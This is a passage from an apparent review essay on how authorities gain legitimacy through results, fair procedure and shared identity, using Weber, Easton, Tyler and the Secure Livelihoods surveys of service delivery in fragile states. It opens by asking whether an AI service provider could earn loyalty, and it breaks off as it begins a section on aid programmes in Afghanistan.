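# Performance, procedural and identity legitimacy, and whether an AI provider could earn loyalty

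## Results, fair procedure and shared identity as sources of legitimacy

Sociologists define legitimacy as the belief among people subject to an authority that it has a right to be obeyed. They may believe this because the authority delivers results, because it decides fairly, or because it is one of their own. Most human rulers have drawn on some mixture of these. An AI system would start with less, because it has no relatives, religion or cause. Yet it might come to supply water, medicine, payments or order in a place where the state has stopped doing so. Albania's government has already given an AI system the title of minister. People would presumably use such a provider, but it is an open question whether they would also obey it when a decision went against them, and defend it when it failed or when somebody else offered more. Most of the evidence comes from human providers. A provider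 here means anyone or anything that supplies a service people depend on, such as a state, an armed group, a foreign donor, a company or an AI system.

### Legitimacy, compliance and loyalty

The definition goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber (1922). In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, he listed the ordinary reasons people obey commands: habit, affection, ideals and calculation of advantage. He thought that even together these are too unreliable to sustain a lasting system of rule, and that a belief in legitimacy normally accompanies them. He considered material interest an especially unreliable basis for rule. A chief whose staff serve him only for gain is in a "relatively unstable" position, presumably because someone else can offer them more.

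Weber was concerned with whether people believe an authority has the right to rule, not whether they are right. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among leaders with a special hold on their followers, while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. Philosophers call an authority's actual right to rule, whatever people believe, normative legitimacy. A government can have that right without people believing it does, or the belief without the right. Here "legitimacy" means the belief unless the text says otherwise.

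Compliance is doing what an authority asks, for any reason, including fear, habit or need. It is easy to observe but is weak evidence of legitimacy. Weber pointed out that people fake loyalty when it benefits them, and that they submit out of helplessness when they see no acceptable alternative. He also refused to count a monopolist's power as authority. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller banks merely has a strong bargaining position. It would have authority if its managers gave the other banks orders and those banks obeyed because they were orders, whatever their content. By the same reasoning, the owner of the only working well in a district has no authority over the people who buy water there, however desperate they are. Weber admitted that the distinction is less clear in practice, since debt can gradually become debt slavery.

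Trust differs from legitimacy in that it is an expectation that someone will act competently and honestly, and it need not involve any right to command. A patient may trust a surgeon completely without thinking she has a right to govern him. Many people also distrust their tax office but still think it is entitled to collect taxes.

Loyalty is the most demanding, since people must be willing to make sacrifices for an authority and stand by it when it fails or a rival offers more. It is visible only under strain, because while services work and there is no apparent competitor, a loyal population looks the same as a merely satisfied one, and a survey of how content people are will not distinguish them.

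### The three sources

Performance legitimacy is acceptance earned through results such as security, water, health care or income. Procedural legitimacy comes from an authority making decisions impartially and by known rules, and giving people a hearing and a way to complain. Identity legitimacy rests on shared kinship, ethnicity, faith, ideology, a founding story or devotion to a leader.

Weber's three types of authority only partly fit this scheme. His legal authority, where people obey an impersonal order and the officials appointed under it, is procedural. His traditional and charismatic types belong mostly under identity, since the first rests on the sanctity of old custom and the second on devotion to an exceptional person. He had no type for performance, but he thought results mattered to charismatic authority, because a leader who goes too long without benefiting his followers will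 probably lose his hold on them. Weber noted that in imperial China a drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance, and he might even lose the throne, because the disaster showed that he lacked the virtue his office required.

Performance becomes a source of legitimacy when people conclude from good results that an authority has a right to decide. If a man obeys the water authority because he wants water, Weber would say he obeys for advantage. The authority becomes legitimate in his eyes when he reasons that it has kept people alive for ten years and is therefore entitled to decide who drills where. People do reason like this, but how often they do, and whether they still believe it after a dry summer, are empirical questions.

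### Support that outlasts failure

The political scientist David Easton gave that question its standard form in *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965). Specific support is what people give an institution in return for meeting their demands, and they withdraw it when the institution stops meeting them. Diffuse support attaches to what an institution is or stands for. Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill that lets people put up with decisions they dislike. Loyalty, as defined above, is roughly diffuse support for which someone has made a sacrifice.

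Easton thought diffuse support comes from upbringing, but that long experience of an authority can also produce it. The second source matters more for an outsider, because if years of good service produce diffuse support, a provider that offers only results could earn loyalty over time.

Menzner and Schweizer (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*. They used a German panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, with 29 waves between October 2016 and October 2024 and about 34,000 respondents. Their eight questions ranged from specific attitudes, such as satisfaction with the chancellor, to diffuse ones, such as opposition to dictatorship and identification with Germany. The diffuse attitudes were steadier. Satisfaction with the chancellor and the government fluctuated, most of all during the Covid pandemic and after the change of government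 in 2021.

There was much less support for the reservoir hypothesis. If the reservoir works as Easton described, people who have been satisfied for some time should lose less faith in the system when something disappoints them. Among respondents with average past satisfaction with the chancellor, a fall of one standard deviation in that satisfaction went with a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in trust in parliament. Among those whose past satisfaction was one standard deviation higher, trust fell by 0.15. This protective effect was larger for views of the economy and absent in most of the other models.

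When a respondent's satisfaction with the chancellor rose by one standard deviation above its usual level, trust in parliament tended to be about 0.15 higher at the next measurement. The effect of trust on later satisfaction was roughly a quarter as large. So good performance strengthens attachment to institutions, but bad performance weakens it by about as much, and a recent good record does little to limit the damage. Menzner and Schweizer measured that record over only the three previous waves, and in a rich democracy where people kept their basic services. Decades of service in a place that had none before could have a different effect. Still, these data give little support to the idea that satisfied users will become loyal.

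### What authoritarian rulers claim

How rulers justify themselves shows what they think makes people accept them. *Identity, procedures and performance* (von Soest and Grauvogel, 2017) compares these justifications across 98 states between 1991 and 2010 and distinguishes six claims. Three concern identity: a founding myth (such as having freed the country), ideology, which the paper takes to include nationalism and religion, and personalism, which centres on the ruler as an individual. The others are procedure, performance and international engagement, where a government points to its standing abroad to impress people at home. International engagement doesn't fit well under results, procedure or identity, and it was also the weakest of the six claims.

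They contacted about 800 country specialists and received 276 completed questionnaires. Each specialist scored, from zero to five, how strongly the country's most recent non-democratic regime had made each claim. Every country but one had at least two answers from experts who were reasonably confident in their own judgement, and more than half had three or more.

The regimes fall into four groups. Closed regimes hold no multi-candidate national elections to choose the executive. Hegemonic regimes hold them and win at least 70 per cent of the votes or seats. Competitive regimes skew elections in their own favour but win a smaller share. The "electoral democracies", a fifth of this "authoritarian" sample, hold broadly free elections but fall short in other ways, so they are only loosely authoritarian. The average scores were as follows.

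| Regimes (number) | Performance | Procedure | Founding myth | Ideology | Personalism | Standing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (22) | 3.48 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 3.38 | 3.14 | 2.17 |
| Hegemonic (19) | 3.71 | 3.52 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 3.41 | 2.50 |
| Competitive (37) | 3.35 | 3.75 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 2.70 | 1.79 |
| Electoral democracies (20) | 3.01 | 3.41 | 2.84 | 2.27 | 2.15 | 1.45 |

von Soest and Grauvogel conclude that closed regimes lean on identity, that regimes with elections lean on procedure, and that all of them appeal to performance. The pattern is real but looser than the summary. In closed regimes performance scores higher than either ideology or personalism, and only the founding myth beats it. Hegemonic regimes, for all their elections, stress performance more than procedure. Closed regimes stand out because they talk about identity more than other regimes do, and they still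 talk about results. No group of rulers seems to think it can do without a claim to deliver, and none relies on that claim alone. These are plain averages over a few dozen regimes, with no controls for wealth, region or war.

All of this concerns what rulers claim, not whether anyone believes them. Turkmenistan's government presented the country as the only one in the world with free water and electricity while rationing both. An expert on China remarked in the survey that growth helps a regime's case only if people credit the regime for it. Von Soest and Grauvogel (2015), in *How Do Non-Democratic Regimes Claim Legitimacy?*, explain that they did not try to measure belief directly because citizens of such states have good reason to hide their opinions, and about a fifth of the experts said they could not tell how far people really accepted the regime. A high score for founding myth therefore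 shows that rulers consider the myth worth repeating, though they may be wrong about that.

### Why fair treatment might produce obedience

Of the three sources, fair procedure has the best-known account of its effect on people, by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught. Among those who had dealt with the police or a court between the interviews, views of legitimacy depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether the outcome had favored them.

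Tyler's explanation is that people judge their standing in a community by how its officials treat them. An official who listens, is polite and applies the same rule to everyone shows a person that he counts as a full member. People value that for its own sake and respond by accepting decisions, including ones that hurt them. The compliance in Tyler's data was self-reported by people in one American city, under institutions that had existed all their lives. If fairness works because it confirms a person's place in a group, it should work best when it comes from someone who can speak for that group. Outsiders would then gain less legitimacy from fair procedures, because the effect of those procedures would depend partly on shared identity.

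David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought Weber was wrong to reduce legitimacy to belief. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he asked instead whether a relationship of power can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people in it, and he gave legitimacy three dimensions. Legality means that rulers acquired and use their power according to established rules. Justifiability means that those rules fit beliefs that rulers and ruled share about where authority properly comes from and what it is for. Acts of consent, such as swearing an oath or voting, publicly acknowledge the authority.

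Legality belongs with procedure. Justifiability can involve any of the three sources. A belief that authority comes from God or the nation points to identity, a belief that it comes from elections points to procedure, and a belief that government exists to keep people safe and fed points to performance. Acts of consent don't correspond to any of the sources, because the sources are reasons for performing them. They are useful because they show that people have committed themselves to an authority, as when they swear an oath to the people who run the pump rather than just drink the water.

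Scholars of the European Union divide legitimacy differently, because the Union decides a great deal and few people feel they belong to it. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who has a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on what government achieves. Between these, Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process of governing is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. She summarizes the three as government by, for and with the people. Schmidt presents these as normative standards for judging the Union, so they need slight adaptation to explain what people accept.

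Output legitimacy corresponds to performance, and throughput legitimacy covers most of procedure. Input legitimacy is harder to place because it involves both procedure and identity. Voting is a procedure, and von Soest and Grauvogel classify both input and throughput as procedural, but two years earlier they had used "input-based" for founding myths, ideology and personalism. Scharpf argued that a minority will accept being outvoted only if it sees the majority as part of the same people, so input legitimacy relies on a shared identity. He thought output legitimacy needs only shared interests, which is about the most encouraging point in this literature for a provider without a common ancestry or creed to appeal to. However, Schmidt (2019) warns in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good process is indispensable but cannot replace either a say in decisions or good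 results.

### A village clinic

An invented case shows how an institution can have one source of legitimacy without the others. A village has a clinic with one nurse and a cupboard of antibiotics. The clinic orders families to keep children with measles at home and collects a small fee from each household. Then the supply lorry stops coming for two months. The reactions below are what one would expect from the theories.

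Suppose the villagers accept the clinic because their children get better there. When the medicine runs out, they buy pills of doubtful quality from a trader. Some stop paying the fee, and by the second month families ignore the measles order too, because the cures were their only reason to obey it. How angry they are depends on what they expected and whom they blame. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, cites work from Burundi in which people who had never expected the state to provide services were not disappointed when it didn't. When the clinic does work, villagers may credit the nurse, the donor whose logo is on the boxes, or nobody. The same review reports that health care may raise approval of a government more than water or sanitation does, but that several studies call the evidence for a gain in state legitimacy "flimsy". The Secure Livelihoods surveys also found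 that better services changed people's view of the state very little.

Suppose instead that the villagers accept the clinic because of how it treats them. A notice on the door says who gets treated first, the nurse follows it, and a committee hears complaints every Friday. When stocks run low, she gives the last doses to the sickest. A father whose son has to wait is upset but can see why, and he keeps paying and obeying the measles order, at least for a while. The clinic would lose this acceptance if the headman's nephew got the last packet through his connections. Interviews in Liberia, Nepal and Colombia, which GSDRC also summarises, suggest that unequal or exclusionary access damages people's view of the state's right to rule. Fair rationing also has a limit, since it can't sustain the father's support for long once there is no medicine left to ration.

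In the third clinic, the nurse is a local woman whose brothers died in the war that freed the valley, and she works for the movement that fought it. When the supply lorry stops coming, people say the government in the capital is blockading them, and they collect money and send two men over the pass to buy medicine. This is loyalty, because they are making a sacrifice for an authority that is currently failing them, and the other two clinics would struggle to get it. But a rumour that the nurse has been selling stock to the other side could destroy that loyalty and drive patients away overnight, even if the clinic had plenty of medicine. If the shortage lasted for years, Weber's warning about leaders who no longer benefit their followers would apply to the movement too.

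Identity can also determine whether people see a service as a benefit. In parts of northern Pakistan, according to GSDRC, many people believed that the polio vaccination programme was a Western scheme, run with their own government's help, to make Muslims infertile. Supplying the vaccine more reliably does nothing to reduce that suspicion and may well increase it.

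## The Secure Livelihoods surveys: better services, little change in how the state is seen

In the 2000s and 2010s, Western aid agencies spent a great deal of money on the idea that a working clinic makes people accept the state that runs it. Mcloughlin (2014), in *When Does Service Delivery Improve the Legitimacy of a Fragile or Conflict-Affected State?*, describes their reasoning, which donors called a "virtuous circle". A state recovering from war supplies clinics, schools and water. People see that it can meet their needs and is trying to, so they come to accept its right to rule. They then obey its laws and pay their taxes, which lets it provide better services. Donors expected this to bring stability, because a government that people obey willingly needs less force.

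There is good evidence that legitimacy makes a country easier to govern. Mcloughlin found much less evidence that services produce legitimacy, but donors relied on that link anyway. In 2012, about 45 per cent of the aid to 50 countries classed as fragile went to services and the economy, and 4 per cent went to what donors called legitimate politics, according to Nixon and Mallett (2017), in *Service delivery, public perceptions and state legitimacy*.

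The Secure Livelihoods Research Consortium, a group of research institutes led by the Overseas Development Institute in London, began testing the theory in 2011. British, Irish and European aid budgets funded the consortium. Britain's aid ministry had itself promoted the virtuous circle, so the researchers had no obvious reason to look for evidence against it.

### How the surveys worked

The consortium interviewed people in places affected by war or insurgency: South Kivu in DR Congo, three districts of Nepal, Swat and Lower Dir in northern Pakistan, three districts of Sri Lanka, and the Lango and Acholi regions of northern Uganda. More than 8,000 people answered in both 2012 and 2015. A third round followed in 2018 in Nepal, Pakistan and Uganda. Between the first round and the third, the sample fell from 3,176 to 2,575 in Nepal, from 2,114 to 1,764 in Pakistan and from 1,857 to 1,513 in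 Uganda, so about four in five people were still in the sample.

Interviewers asked about health care, schools, water, welfare payments and help with earning a living. They then asked how far the decisions of those in power reflected the respondent's own priorities, on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the government cared about the respondent's opinions, yes or no. They asked these last two questions once about local and once about central government, which gave four measures.

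All four measure approval, so they are weak evidence about legitimacy in the strict sense. Nixon and Mallett admit this and treat people's view of government as one step between services and legitimacy. If better services don't improve even that view, the first stage of the donors' theory is doubtful.

Interviewing the same people twice lets researchers compare changes in services with changes in opinion. If a woman's walk to the clinic falls from an hour to 20 minutes, they can check whether her opinion of the local council rose more than that of a neighbour whose walk stayed the same. Her ethnicity, upbringing and general cheerfulness can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both years, but it could still be due to something else that changed for her between the interviews.

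### What changed people's minds between 2012 and 2015

Across the five countries, people whose journey to a clinic or water point got shorter, or who began to receive welfare payments or other help, generally did not come to think better of the government. There were a few exceptions. In Pakistan, people who received a welfare payment thought better of local government, and in northern Uganda, where services had been almost absent, access to health care and schooling made a marginal difference.

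Journey time is a crude measure of access. Villagers in Rolpa, in the hills of Nepal, told interviewers that they cared more about a health centre's cost and quality than its distance. Some people in Pakistan were pleased to be walking further for water than before, apparently because the area had become safe enough for them to reach a better source. But the donors' theory was often applied just as crudely, with success measured by the number of clinics built, and that version of the theory failed.

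Satisfaction with services was only slightly better at predicting how people saw the state. In Sri Lanka and, less certainly, in Uganda, people who became happier with their health care also came to think better of local government. *Reconstructing our understanding of the link between services and state legitimacy* (McCullough, Lacroix and Hennessey, 2020) reports no such link for other services in those two countries, or for any service in Nepal, Pakistan or DR Congo. In most places, respondents said that the government took no notice of them, even though they said they were satisfied with their services.

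Who provided the service also seemed to matter little, except for water. Coming to regard their clinic as state-run did not improve people's opinion of the government in any country, and in DR Congo it lowered their opinion of the central government. When people came to see the state as their water supplier, their opinion of central government improved in DR Congo and Uganda, and their opinion of both central and local government improved in Nepal. Respondents were often unsure who ran a facility, and they changed their answer much more often than they changed facilities. In South Sudan, where foreign charities delivered most services, some people gave the government credit for coordinating them.

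Donors had worried that charities would take the credit that the state needed. Mcloughlin summarises research in Zambia that gives this worry some support. People there who credited non-state providers with their services had less confidence in the government and were less willing to pay taxes. The five-country results suggest that this is not a general rule. They don't show whether the charities themselves gained anything, because the consortium was interested in the state's legitimacy.

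Bad experiences had a clearer effect. People who ran into more problems with services than before lowered their opinion of local government in Nepal and Uganda, and of both levels of government in Pakistan. These problems may have resembled those described in interviews in Sierra Leone, where patients complained of rude clinic staff and some villagers thought the staff identified poor people by their clothes and treated them worst. Nixon and Mallett conclude that services damage a government's reputation more readily than they improve it. This finding is less encouraging for donors than the German panel data of Menzner and Schweizer, in which good and bad performance changed attachment to institutions by similar amounts.

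The results on procedure were mixed. People who learned of more ways to complain about services came to think better of both levels of government in Nepal and Sri Lanka, and of local government in Uganda. In Pakistan and DR Congo they did not. *Are public services the building blocks of state legitimacy?* (Nixon, Mallett and McCullough, 2017) reports a different pattern for the first round alone. In 2012, people who knew how to complain had a better opinion of government than those who didn't in Nepal, Pakistan and Uganda, but not in Sri Lanka.

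In Pakistan, people who knew of a complaints procedure liked the government more, but learning of one didn't change their opinion. A likely explanation is that well-connected people both hear about such procedures and benefit from the state. A procedure may also have little effect on opinion if using it is risky. One man in Sri Lanka said that he and his neighbours could not challenge the local official because the official would leave them out of the next welfare programme.

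Ethnicity, place and national politics mattered more than any of this. The table, based on figures in Nixon and Mallett, shows the percentage of respondents who thought the government cared about their opinions, and the change in percentage points.

| Country | Central, 2012 | Central, 2015 | Change | Local, 2012 | Local, 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 44.0 | 65.3 | +21.3 | 60.3 | 57.9 | −2.4 |
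| Pakistan | 4.0 | 21.5 | +17.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | +22.3 |
| Uganda | 36.2 | 45.0 | +8.8 | 41.1 | 46.4 | +5.3 |
| Nepal | 21.2 | 22.0 | +0.8 | 33.8 | 44.2 | +10.4 |
| DR Congo | 45.3 | 29.5 | −15.8 | 50.3 | 50.8 | +0.5 |

The two biggest shifts in opinion came after major political changes. Pakistan had new national and provincial governments by 2015 and had just brought back elected local councils. In Sri Lanka, voters in the north had helped to elect a new president. Opinion of central government there rose by 21 points, while opinion of local government fell slightly. Nobody can prove that politics caused these shifts, because the events affected everyone in each country, leaving no comparison group. But in Pakistan, opinion rose more in Swat, where the party governing the province also won the district, than in Lower Dir, where it didn't.

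A 20-point jump after an election looks like what Easton called specific support, which changes with the people in office. The consortium's questions were meant to measure something steadier. Nixon and Mallett concede that it is hard to separate views of the state from views of the government of the day in surveys, and suggest that in fragile countries the two may really be hard to tell apart.

Ethnicity was also a strong predictor. In Sri Lanka, Sinhalese respondents preferred central government and Tamils preferred local government. This may reflect identity legitimacy, with each group favouring the officials most like itself. But officials have also treated ethnic groups differently, and the survey can't separate the effect of that treatment from the effect of identity.

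### The 2018 legitimacy index

For the third round, the consortium tried to measure legitimacy itself. It built an index in four steps, using Beetham's three dimensions (legality, justifiability and acts of consent) and a method that the political scientist Bruce Gilley had used in 2006 to compare 72 countries.

1. The researchers chose questions for each dimension. For legality, they asked whether people trusted the army, the police and the courts, and whether elections were free of threats, bribes and false counts. For justifiability, they picked laws that people in each country disagreed about. Ugandans said whether the state should punish motorcyclists who ride without a helmet, Nepalis whether it should fine people who don't pay their taxes, and Pakistanis whether businesses in Swat and Lower Dir should pay the same taxes as those elsewhere. The old question about whether the government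 cares also went here. For consent, people said whether they had voted and whether they would join a protest in their area.
2. They put all the answers on a common scale, so that each question had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula is: score = 5 + (answer − average answer) ÷ standard deviation.
3. They averaged the scores within each dimension.
4. They averaged the three results, so that each dimension made up a third of the index.

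Someone one standard deviation above average on every legality question, and average on everything else, scores (6 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 5.33. The index only ranks people within a sample. Because the average is set to 5, the index can't show whether Ugandans accept their state more than Nepalis accept theirs, or whether either group accepts its state at all.

The index comes closer to measuring legitimacy than the earlier questions did, but some of its components are weak. Trusting the army, the police and the courts is not the same as accepting their authority. Willingness to protest is also an odd sign of dissent, since Beetham himself thought that where a state's legitimacy is strong, protesters usually want a reform within the system. No question covered what people had given up for the state, or would give up, so the index doesn't measure loyalty.

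The researchers then looked for links between the index and several dozen facts about each person. As before, access to services had no effect. The table shows results for some of the other factors. The first number in each cell is the difference in index points associated with the factor. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least that large by chance if there were no link.

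| | Nepal | Pakistan | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with health centre | 0.00 (0.97) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.24) |
| Satisfied with schools | not included | 0.03 (0.21) | 0.13 (0.04) |
| Drinking water clean and safe | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.71) |
| Government provides the water | −0.01 (0.87) | 0.06 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.00) |
| Each additional problem with services | −0.01 (0.71) | −0.05 (0.00) | −0.05 (0.01) |
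| Each additional complaints procedure known | 0.01 (0.48) | 0.02 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.48) |

McCullough and colleagues count a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.1. By that standard, one service mattered in each country: water in Nepal, health care in Pakistan and education in Uganda. They spend most of their later argument trying to explain this pattern.

The pattern may not need much explaining. Satisfaction with health care was associated with the same difference in legitimacy, 0.07, in Pakistan and Uganda. It counts as significant only in Pakistan, where the estimate was more precise because it drew on 850 people, compared with 451 in Uganda. Clean water was associated with a difference of 0.08 in Nepal and 0.07 in Pakistan, and these results fell just on either side of the cut-off for significance. If we ignore the cut-off, good services of several kinds may go with slightly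 higher legitimacy, but the samples are too small to tell which services matter where.

There are other reasons for caution. The calculations used only 498 of the 2,575 people interviewed in Nepal, 451 of 1,513 in Uganda and 850 of 1,764 in Pakistan. The rest had presumably failed to answer at least one of the many questions used, and people who answer everything may not be typical. Each calculation also included more than 50 factors, so about five would pass the 0.1 test by luck alone. Of the table's eight results for satisfaction or water quality, only the one for Pakistani health care might survive a strict correction for running eight tests.

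The legitimacy questions were also new in 2018, so the researchers could only compare different people's answers at one point in time, rather than track changes in the same people's answers as a panel normally allows. Contented people may speak well of both their school and their state. The samples represent the areas surveyed, not whole countries, though donors had such areas in mind.

Even taken at face value, the effects are small. In Pakistan, people in the Swat communities surveyed scored 0.14 to 0.19 higher on the index than people in Haya Sarai, in Lower Dir, a gap at least twice the one associated with good health care. In Uganda, people from households displaced by the war scored 0.21 lower. All the factors together explained less than a third of the variation among respondents within Nepal and within Uganda, and about a fifth within Pakistan.

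Two of the results deserved more attention than they got. Problems with services again went with a worse view of the state in Pakistan and Uganda, three years later and on a new measure, which makes this about the most reliable finding of the project. People who got their water from the government also rated the state higher in both countries, by about as much as the difference for good health care in Pakistan. Together with the earlier results from DR Congo, Nepal and Uganda, this suggests that who provides the service matters for water, even if it doesn't for clinics.

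### Why one service and not another

After the first phase, the consortium thought of legitimacy as a transaction in which citizens judge the state as a supplier. On this view, people accept a state if it gives them what they want in a way they consider right. The researchers still emphasised fair process more than results.

The researchers came to doubt this because they couldn't predict which services would affect legitimacy. Whether a service was improving didn't explain it. Satisfaction with schools in Pakistan had risen steadily without any link to legitimacy, while water seemed to matter in Nepal even as more people were becoming unhappy with it. The researchers went back to Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka for long interviews, looking especially for cases where people had protested against the state or refused to cooperate with it.

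In Rajanganaya, a rice-growing area in Sri Lanka, the state decided to supply the whole community with drinking water, using some of the water from an irrigation reservoir. More people would have clean water, which should have gained the state approval, but the rice farmers protested. They depended on the reservoir, and for years the state had been telling them that the rice farmer was the essence of the Sri Lankan nation. They thought a state that understood its duties would have looked after their fields first.

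McCullough and colleagues conclude that the state and social groups "co-construct" legitimacy. What people think the state owes them depends on which group they belong to and on that group's place in the country's division of power and benefits, rather than on a fixed list of wants. The state's own stories also help form this view. A service becomes salient when it is part of a dispute over how power and benefits are divided. If the dispute is about something else, the service can improve substantially without affecting legitimacy.

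Swat's history fits this well. In the 1960s it was a small principality within Pakistan, and a few families of the Yusufzai, a Pashtun group, owned most of the land. Its health care was good for the time, with 16 hospitals, 611 beds and free medicine for just under a million people. After Pakistan absorbed Swat in 1969, a new national government promised land reform. Tenants stopped paying rent and fought their landlords with guns, in a conflict over land rather than health care.

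Fifty years later, health care had become part of the class conflict. Poorer people told the researchers that hospital staff treated them without respect, while richer people said they could see a doctor first. The Pakistani Taliban had been saying that the state served only the rich, and humiliating treatment in hospitals seemed to confirm this. There had still been no protests about health care in Swat, so McCullough and colleagues describe the issue as only partly salient.

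In Nepal's southern plains, the dispute was over citizenship. Many young Madhesi, members of a large minority there, had no citizenship certificate, and without one they couldn't get a job at home or work abroad anywhere except India. When interviewers asked which functions of the state were important, people talked about certificates, customary law and recognition of their religion, and seldom mentioned clinics, schools or water. Up to 46 per cent of the Nepalis in the survey used private clinics, but they apparently didn't see the poor quality of public clinics as an insult to their group.

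The idea of salience fits these cases, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. The researchers developed it after seeing the survey results, and it accounts for only one of the three services they tried to explain. They admit they don't know why water mattered in Nepal, and they did no new interviews in Uganda. They also looked for services in places where people were already in revolt, so they were unlikely to find a bitterly disputed service that had left a state's legitimacy intact. A better test would be to name the salient service in advance and then see whether improving it changed how people saw the state.

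### Fair treatment in Nepal and unfair admissions in Sri Lanka

Fisk and Cherney's *Pathways to Institutional Legitimacy in Post-Conflict Societies* (2017) gives procedure a bigger role. It used two rounds of a panel survey in Nepal and, according to McCullough and colleagues' summary, found that legitimacy was more strongly associated with fair procedure than with services, infrastructure or a fair distribution of benefits. This fits Tyler's findings in Chicago, and it comes from a much poorer country that had recently fought a civil war.

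Their measure of legitimacy is open to dispute, however, because it is mostly a measure of trust. They asked people whether they trusted, respected and had confidence in the government, and whether it worked in the best interests of the Nepalese people. Someone who thinks officials are fair will readily agree that the government works for the nation, so part of the link between perceived fairness and legitimacy may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

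The consortium's interviews suggest a limit to what fair procedure can do. Nepalis talked about how the state treated people of their caste, religion or region, and seldom about how an official had treated them personally. In Swat almost everyone paid bribes. The landowning Yusufzai thought of a bribe as a fee for getting something done, while poorer people called it extortion and took it as proof that the state was against them. The officials may have been ruder to the poor. But if groups interpret the same act differently, an authority's procedural legitimacy depends partly on identity.

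Mcloughlin's later work, *When the virtuous circle unravels* (2018), describes how the Sri Lankan state did serious harm by changing its university admission rules. Tamils saw the new rules as unfair to them, and their anger helped aggravate the armed insurrection in the north. Mcloughlin argues that people treat a service as a sign of the state's real values, so unfairness in even a narrow area can discredit the whole state.

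McCullough and colleagues reply that the admission rules did so much damage because Tamils and Sinhalese were already in dispute over what each group got from the state. They doubt that the change would have had the same effect otherwise. This can't be tested, but the two accounts are compatible, and neither shows that fair admissions would have increased affection for the state.

It can also be hard to say what fair treatment would be. Mcloughlin cites research finding that in Iraq after 2003, extending services to previously excluded groups reduced the state's overall gain in legitimacy, because the formerly dominant groups, mainly Sunni, saw the change as a loss. The rice farmers of Rajanganaya felt much the same about drinking water.

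### South Sudan, where liberation outweighed poor services

South Sudan became independent in 2011, after decades of war against the government in Khartoum. Its public services were dismal. The few improvements after the 2005 peace agreement were confined to the towns, and some rural areas had been better off during the war, when a large foreign relief operation supplied them. Many people still saw the new state as legitimate because they credited the movement that had fought the war with freeing them, which mattered more to them than public services.

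This is identity legitimacy based on a founding story, which the movement worked to maintain. Its supporters compared the country to a small child learning to crawl, which made poor performance a reason for patience. In 2014 a former foreign minister told donors in Oslo that nobody throws a toddler out of the window for breaking a few glasses.

It is less clear how much of that patience was loyalty, because people with low expectations would have given the same answers in interviews as people devoted to the cause. People in the countryside had never received much from any state and expected foreign agencies to provide services, so few were disappointed when the government didn't.

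The founding story also worked better for some South Sudanese than for others. Lou Nuer and Murle people in Jonglei sympathised with a young and poor government, but thought that another ethnic group, the Dinka, dominated it and neglected their security. Murle who had fled to the capital were angrier still. After fighting broke out between factions of the ruling movement in 2013, a separate survey in the west of the country found a 10 per cent rise in negative views of central government. The fighting also forced the consortium to cancel the second round of its survey, so the evidence for South Sudan comes mainly from interviews.

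### States that do without some people's acceptance

McCullough and colleagues found that a state may need the acceptance of only certain groups to survive, whereas the donors' theory assumes that it needs to be legitimate. On a tea plantation at Nawalapitiya in Sri Lanka, they interviewed Estate Tamils, a minority separate from the Tamils of the north. The state leaves the plantation company to provide for its workers. Workers whom the company neglects can in theory go to a labour tribunal, but in practice they have to go through trade unions that they regard as exploitative, or find a Sinhalese neighbour with connections.

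The Sri Lankan state has lost little by this. Estate Tamils are few and can't do it much harm, so officials feel little pressure to win them over. Estate Tamils' obedience looks like the helpless submission Weber described, and an observer who counted only acts of obedience could easily mistake it for acceptance.

States pay more attention to groups that can cause trouble. For a long time Nepal's rulers had little need to consider the Madhesi or the Tharu, another people of the southern plains. Both became better organised after the Maoist uprising and held protests, some of them violent. The state generally answered with repression, but it also made concessions. After concerted Tharu protests, it abolished a system of bonded labour that had tied many Tharu to landowners. McCullough and colleagues advise donors to look for moments like this, when a state has reason to bargain with a group.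 They think more spending on clinics and schools is unlikely to make people see a state as legitimate where it mainly uses force.

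## Afghanistan: aid programmes and Taliban courts

The Secure Livelihoods researchers studied existing services, so they could not be certain whether a better clinic or something else had changed a person's opinion. In Afghanistan, two teams avoided this problem by assigning aid at random during a war. Afghans also had a rival authority to compare with their government. The Taliban, an Islamist movement with its base among the Pashtun ethnic group, ruled from 1996 until American-led forces overthrew them in 2001. Within a few years they were fighting the new government in Kabul and trying cases in villages that it nominally governed.

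The government's foreign backers strongly believed that material benefits would win support. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) quotes a US Army field manual: "People support the source that meets their needs." The Taliban had much less to give away but could offer a quick verdict under religious law. Few wars come closer to setting material results against justice and a shared faith. The contrast isn't complete, though, because Kabul also ran courts and called itself an Islamic republic, and the Taliban killed people who informed on them.

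### Wells, electricity and elected councils in 500 villages

The National Solidarity Programme was Afghanistan's largest development programme. A ministry in Kabul ran it, foreign donors paid for it, and 29 charities helped carry it out. Each village elected a council of men and women by secret ballot. The council then received a grant of $200 per household, up to $60,000, for projects it chose with the villagers. The programme therefore combined results, such as a new well, with procedure, by giving villagers a say in the choice of projects.

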